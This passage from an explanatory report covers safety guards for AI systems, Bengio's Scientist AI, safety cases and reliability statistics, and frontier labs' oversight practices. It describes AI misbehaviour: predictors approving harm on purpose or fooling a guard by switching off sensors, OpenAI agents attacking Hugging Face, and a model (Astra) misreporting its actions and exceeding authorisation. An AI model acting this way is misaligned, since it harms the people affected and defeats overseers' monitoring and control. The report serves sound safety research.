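Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. The first also requires the operator to know roughly how large that prior is. If the true theory is one of a million with equal priors, an operator who wants 95% confidence has to set $\alpha$ below 5 in 100 million. The guard then keeps almost every theory that the evidence has not firmly refuted, and any one of them can block an action.

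Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the guard in a simulated game. In each of up to 25 rounds, a program chooses one of ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. Some features add to the reward, but the program does not know which, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ theories about which ones do. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so pursuing high rewards conflicts with safety.

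In 10,000 games per setting, a guard with $\alpha$ near 0 blocked almost every choice, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guard that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test may have favoured the guard that used the average, because the program's prior matched how the researchers generated the games. In real use the prior could be wrong, which might give the cautious guard more of an advantage.

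### Scientist AI

A guard that can judge any action has to predict a great deal about the world, including how people will react, so it may itself be a very capable AI system. If it acquired goals of its own in training, it could approve a harmful action on purpose. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed the Scientist AI, a system meant to predict events without trying to influence them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that training a predictor of this kind is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

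The first requirement for the Scientist AI is that it learns from labelled statements. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text and may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, in the process. In the Scientist AI's training data, measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Most other material is labelled as something somebody said, for example that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards. The truth of the claim is a separate variable, whose probability the predictor has to estimate. An operator can then ask whether a pipe will burst, rather than what an engineer would write about it.

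The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world, given these data. A component called the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, such as "the pipe is corroded". The predictor estimates their probabilities and uses them to calculate the answer, so the statements form a trace. The answer depends on these statements more directly than it may depend on an ordinary chain of thought. However, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still encode beliefs that it cannot express in words.

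They also require that developers never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, or select the version whose answers led to the best results. A predictor rewarded for accuracy measured after its forecasts are published could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome even without such rewards. Suppose that if a bank publishes a probability $q$ of a run on its deposits, the true probability becomes $0.1 + 0.5q$. A forecast of 10% would then be wrong, because publishing it would raise the probability to 15%. Only a forecast of 20% would be correct, since $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. The Scientist AI would treat publication as an intervention and look for such a value. Some questions have several such values, such as 5% and 90%, and the choice between them partly determines what happens. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave this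 choice to a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit.

This outer program also contains the guard. It withholds an answer or action if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too far above the risk of doing nothing. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guard, its use carries a risk of harm above a set limit. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

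$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Before training, all possible predictors can be grouped by their loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the limit on how much training can increase this share within a group. If the share is at most one in a million and training increases it at most a hundredfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

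The inequality follows from these definitions by simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. If a harmful plan needs 20 false clearances, and a random predictor gives each with an independent probability of 10%, only one predictor in $10^{20}$ gives them all. But a single flaw in a network, such as a tendency to underestimate damage to old pipes, could cause all 20 errors at once. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training would not favour dangerous predictors if nothing in it rewards their effects. This is plausible, but a harmful tendency could still happen to accompany something that training does reward.

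The theorem allows for approximate inference, with predictors at any distance from the exact posterior, as long as dangerous predictors are rare at each distance and training does not favour them. The separate argument that the predictor will be accurate assumes that the approximation approaches the exact posterior with more computation and that the models considered include a correct causal model.

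The prior matters more for safety, because the theorem measures harm by the exact posterior, not by what actually happens. If the prior and the data give a burst in a badly corroded pipe a posterior probability of only 0.1%, a perfect predictor would approve the increase in pressure and would not count as dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question. They also exclude misuse and harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes.

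### Objections and replies

Critics can object that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and social world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate prediction would have to be possible. However, such predictions might exist only inside a network that nobody can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of people may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

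Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that regulators and the public can at least challenge those assumptions when the model is explicit. They also point out that a model can be much simpler than the behaviour it is used to judge. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. It is unknown whether this also holds for models of a town or an economy.

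Engineers have built good models by hand for limited settings, such as aircraft controllers. These three papers report only one test of a guard with a learned world model, the exploding game, and ARIA describes no such guard in its accounts of the programme. So these projects provide no evidence yet that the approach works beyond small environments.

Harm is also hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may fail once a system optimises for it. For example, a specification that counts only recorded bursts would allow a plan that switches off the pressure sensors.

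One reply is to start with narrower specifications, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser not make certain pathogens. Another is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a safe distance from people, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The guard of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues learns from data about harm instead of relying on a written definition, but this raises the problem of the switched-off sensors in another form.

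As long as the sensors work, the theory that the data show actual harm predicts the same observations as the theory that they show only recorded harm, so no amount of such evidence can separate them. With a low enough $\alpha$, the guard very probably keeps both theories and can block a first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeds, the false records become evidence for the wrong theory, and the guard may eventually drop the right one.

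A third objection is that nobody can compute exact posteriors over theories of the whole world. The usual reply is to train a neural network to approximate them, improve the approximation with more computation, and block the action or abstain when the remaining uncertainty is large. But the tests of Bayesian neural networks showed that such estimates become less reliable when inputs change, as they would with a new kind of dangerous plan. An agent could also learn to find actions whose risk the guard underestimates. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved.

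A cautious guard may also block so much useful work that operators switch it off. Some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the guard collects, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues have not established a limit on how much this would restrict the agent. One remedy they suggest is to have a human mentor demonstrate safe actions.

It can also help to compare the risk of each action with the risk of doing nothing, as the Scientist AI would. A probabilistic shield can similarly compare each action with the safest one available. If the old pipe has a 29% chance of bursting at its present pressure and a 30% chance after the increase, blocking the increase prevents almost none of the risk. Small increases in risk can add up, so the guard also has to compare the whole plan with doing nothing.

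## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Before a guard can judge individual actions, somebody has to decide whether to switch on both the guard and the system it watches. Safety-critical industries often base such decisions on a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on those industries' experience to rethink safety cases for the most capable AI systems. A safety case can combine proofs, test results and causal analyses in one argument, so a reviewer can look for its weakest point.

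### From evidence to a claim

Suppose the town's water system has an emergency cut-off, in which a small neural network reads the pressure sensors and shuts a valve if the pressure exceeds 10 bar. The main claim is that the cut-off fails on at most one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. The engineers support this claim with several smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
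|---|---|---|
| The network orders the valve shut for every sensor reading above 10 bar | A verifier's proof | A sensor may give a wrong reading |
| A slow motor, since replaced, caused the one failure in early trials | Replays that changed only the motor | The failure may have had a second cause |
| The complete cut-off works | Thousands of test demands without a failure | Real emergencies may differ from the tests |
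| The proof and the tests concern the installed version | Version records and logs | Somebody may have retrained the network since |

The argument has to include the reasons why the smaller claims support the main one. In this design, a failure requires a wrong sensor reading, a wrong command from the network or a valve that does not shut. If the proof rules out wrong commands, the sensors are wrong on at most 2 demands in 10,000 and the valve sticks on at most 5, then the cut-off fails on at most 7 demands in 10,000. This limit holds even if the faults tend to occur together.

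Here the engineers count every wrong sensor reading as a failure, even though the valve might still shut in time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, call this a cautious way to handle an assumption that may not hold. They also warn that if a proof contains an error, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Testing the complete cut-off is therefore useful even with a proof, and may reveal failures nobody had thought of.

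### How many clean tests it takes

An assessor who knows nothing about the cut-off might start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ independent demands without a failure, her posterior probability that the true failure probability $X$ is at most $p$ is

$$P(X \leq p \mid n \text{ clean demands}) = 1 - (1-p)^{n+1}$$

For a limit of one failure in 1,000, this reaches 99% after 4,602 clean demands. For a limit of one in 10,000, it takes about 46,000, ten times as many. If one test fails and the engineers change nothing, the first figure rises to about 6,600. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound requires almost the same number of clean tests.

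The formula assumes that the tests resemble real demands and that one failure does not make the next more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the second assumption and adds another unknown, the probability of a failure straight after a failure. Suppose the cut-off fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, but a jammed valve usually stays jammed, so 90% of failures are followed by another on the next demand. Failures then come in runs of about ten, separated by long stretches without any. Such a cut-off has about a 63% chance of passing 4,602 tests in a row, compared with 1% if its failures were independent.

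### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Regulators of passenger aircraft have long asked for fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without failure. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running side by side, the test would take about 114 years.

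Fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure by a factor of less than four. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so part of the earlier test record no longer applies.

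Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining tests with other evidence would raise the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not nearly enough. One solution is to design the rest of the system so that safety depends less on the software. At the time, draft guidelines for British nuclear plants did not let anyone assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software. The town could similarly limit its reliance on software by adding a mechanical relief valve that opens at high pressure without a computer.

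### The worst prior an assessor cannot rule out

When failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. The uniform prior gives a 50% probability that the cut-off fails on more than half of all demands, which no engineer would believe of a carefully built device. But a more optimistic prior may contain assumptions nobody can justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior distribution. The assessor asserts only what she can defend, and a theorem identifies, among all the priors consistent with her assertions, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Suppose she will assert only 90% confidence that the cut-off fails on at most one demand in 100,000, but wants 99% confidence that it fails on at most one in 1,000.

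For clean tests, the worst prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. An unacceptable cut-off with that failure rate is the hardest to detect, because it passes more tests than any worse one. With $\theta$ for the 90%, $\epsilon$ for one in 100,000 and $p$ for one in 1,000, the confidence after $n$ clean demands is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

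Confidence reaches 99% after about 2,420 failure-free demands, roughly half as many as with the uniform prior. If the assessor can defend only 50% prior confidence instead of 90%, about 4,640 are needed. No amount of failure-free testing would support a limit below one in 100,000, because she has not claimed that the probability of failure is any lower than that.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developer in their example aims to be 100 times safer.

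A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which uses no prior, implies that a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the developer has reached its goal, but 476 million if she is only 10% sure. These two figures are illustrations, not assessments of an actual car. Even 69 million miles is more than three times the 20 million that Waymo, a leading developer, had driven when Zhao and colleagues wrote.

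### How a proof can justify a stronger prior

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor base the 90% partly on history, by asking how many systems that engineers verified in a similar way later turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a perfect record. If all $n$ earlier systems succeeded and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is

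$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Eight successful systems without a failure justify 90% confidence that the next one will succeed, and 99% confidence requires 98. This calculation assumes that the new system is of the same kind as the earlier ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. For a new type of learned system, there may be no record of earlier systems to count, in which case the confidence figure is based on judgement.

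With a proof, the assessor no longer has to consider every pressure reading that the network might handle wrongly, and her remaining doubts concern the verifier, the sensors, the valve and the version. If the proof raises her confidence from 50% to 90%, she needs about 2,200 fewer tests. A proof that covers small changes to a few photographs would justify a much smaller increase in confidence in a car's vision system. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely mainly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods.

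*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the same calculation among its methods for building safety cases. It notes that high prior confidence could reduce the road testing a car needs to a feasible level. This reduction is only as sound as the reasons for that confidence, so the safety case has to include them.

### Updates and new uses

After an update, the assessor has to decide how far the old tests still apply. Suppose the car's old version has covered 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version must drive about 19 million more. If she is 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed.

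This happens because the strong prior applied to the old version, while the assessor knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The old version may have been almost perfect and the new one just over the limit, and the old miles cannot rule this out. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles with the old version even increase the number required of the new one, because they make this possibility more probable. The same calculation applies if the developer takes an unchanged car to a new city.

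After retraining a network, engineers can rerun the verifier, though the original property may no longer be provable. Repeating millions of miles of driving would cost more, which gives them a practical reason to put the critical function in a small component that they rarely change.

A language model can meet new conditions when people start giving it longer tasks, even if its version and place of deployment stay the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how a long-running model in limited internal use failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

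### Aviation

The committee that drafted the aviation software standard DO-178B in 1992 declined to set numerical limits on the probability of software errors, because it had too little confidence in the available methods for estimating that probability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the draft instead gave guidelines on good practice and documentation. They object that this amounts to requiring a very low failure rate and then certifying the software by a method that cannot show it meets that rate.

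The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach to learned systems, called learning assurance, in which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the system performs well enough on new inputs. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study of how formal methods could help. Their example was a network that estimates from sensor data how much longer a mechanical bearing will last.

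Such a network's estimate should not change sharply when the input changes slightly, and it should not get longer when signs of wear increase. A verifier can check both properties over a defined range of inputs. The proofs cannot show that the training data represent real bearings or that the estimates are accurate, so those claims depend on data reviews, tests and engineering judgement. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and in November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal guidance.

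### Frontier laboratories

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments that year. The company thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was "probably infeasible", but wanted a clear and checkable argument, ideally ending in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

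*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how a decision to deploy could use an error rate. A developer would have to argue that training leaves the system with a low error rate, that the rate stays below a limit during deployment, and that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that rate. A widely used system makes many errors even at a low rate, so the last claim is credible only if no single error can cause a disaster.

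After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to write safety cases for training. Its 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and considers them harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

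According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training and not deployment. The evidence they call for is of different types:

| Part of the case | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Reviews of the training data, and checks for models that exploit flawed tasks or recognise tests | Testing and judgement |
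| Containment | Repeated attempts by models to break out of the isolated environment | Testing |
| Monitoring | How many known kinds of misbehaviour the monitor catches | Testing |
| Investigation of serious incidents | Experiments that remove one factor or sample part of a run again | Causal |

None of these measures is a formal proof. Deciding whether the evidence is enough also takes judgement, as a Chinese news report on the guidelines explains (卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and OpenAI plans to pause all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case.

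By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Tests had already stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more often went beyond what the user had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the plan for safety cases but doubted it would be enough.

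OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The claim about training is causal, and Apollo will have access to training data and intermediate versions of the models. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internal computation.

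Apollo's claims depend on one another. A clean log is strong evidence that a model has not attempted subversion only if monitorability is high. Suppose an assessor puts the probability of an attempt at 10%, and the logs then show none. The probability falls to about 5% if monitors would have detected an attempt half the time, and to about 0.6% if they would have detected it 95% of the time.

The assessors' access matters too. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

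### False precision

Some engineers object that a figure such as 99% looks far more exact than the knowledge behind it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from features such as a program's structure, because its drafters lacked confidence in the results. The paper also notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

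The calculations for cars give this objection some support. Suppose a car has caused one death and its developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes at most 4.12 fatal events per billion miles. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the developer's goal, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it must drive 3.9 billion miles in total. They assume that no car can be safer than one fatal event in $10^{15}$ miles, because tyres and engines can always fail. Under the worst prior, a car that meets the goal has exactly this rate, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. The same formula would require only about 2.2 billion miles if the limit were one in $10^{12}$ miles, and nobody can know the limit precisely enough to choose between the two.

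But anyone with the formula can find this dependence by changing one number, and then ask the developer to justify the number they chose. If the team writes in its safety case only that it is highly confident, a critic has nothing to recalculate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical limits where society sets them for other risks.

A prior that is cautious for one question can mislead if the assessor reuses it for another. The worst prior for the 99% claim about the cut-off gives an expected failure rate of about 2.0 per 100,000 demands after 2,420 tests without a failure. Another prior that fits the same assertion gives about 2.6. Zhao and colleagues warn that no prior is the worst for every question, and that reusing one in this way leads to unjustified optimism.

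Outsiders can challenge a number only if they can see how the developer obtained it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, late in 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published perplexity values for its own models but calculated them on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.
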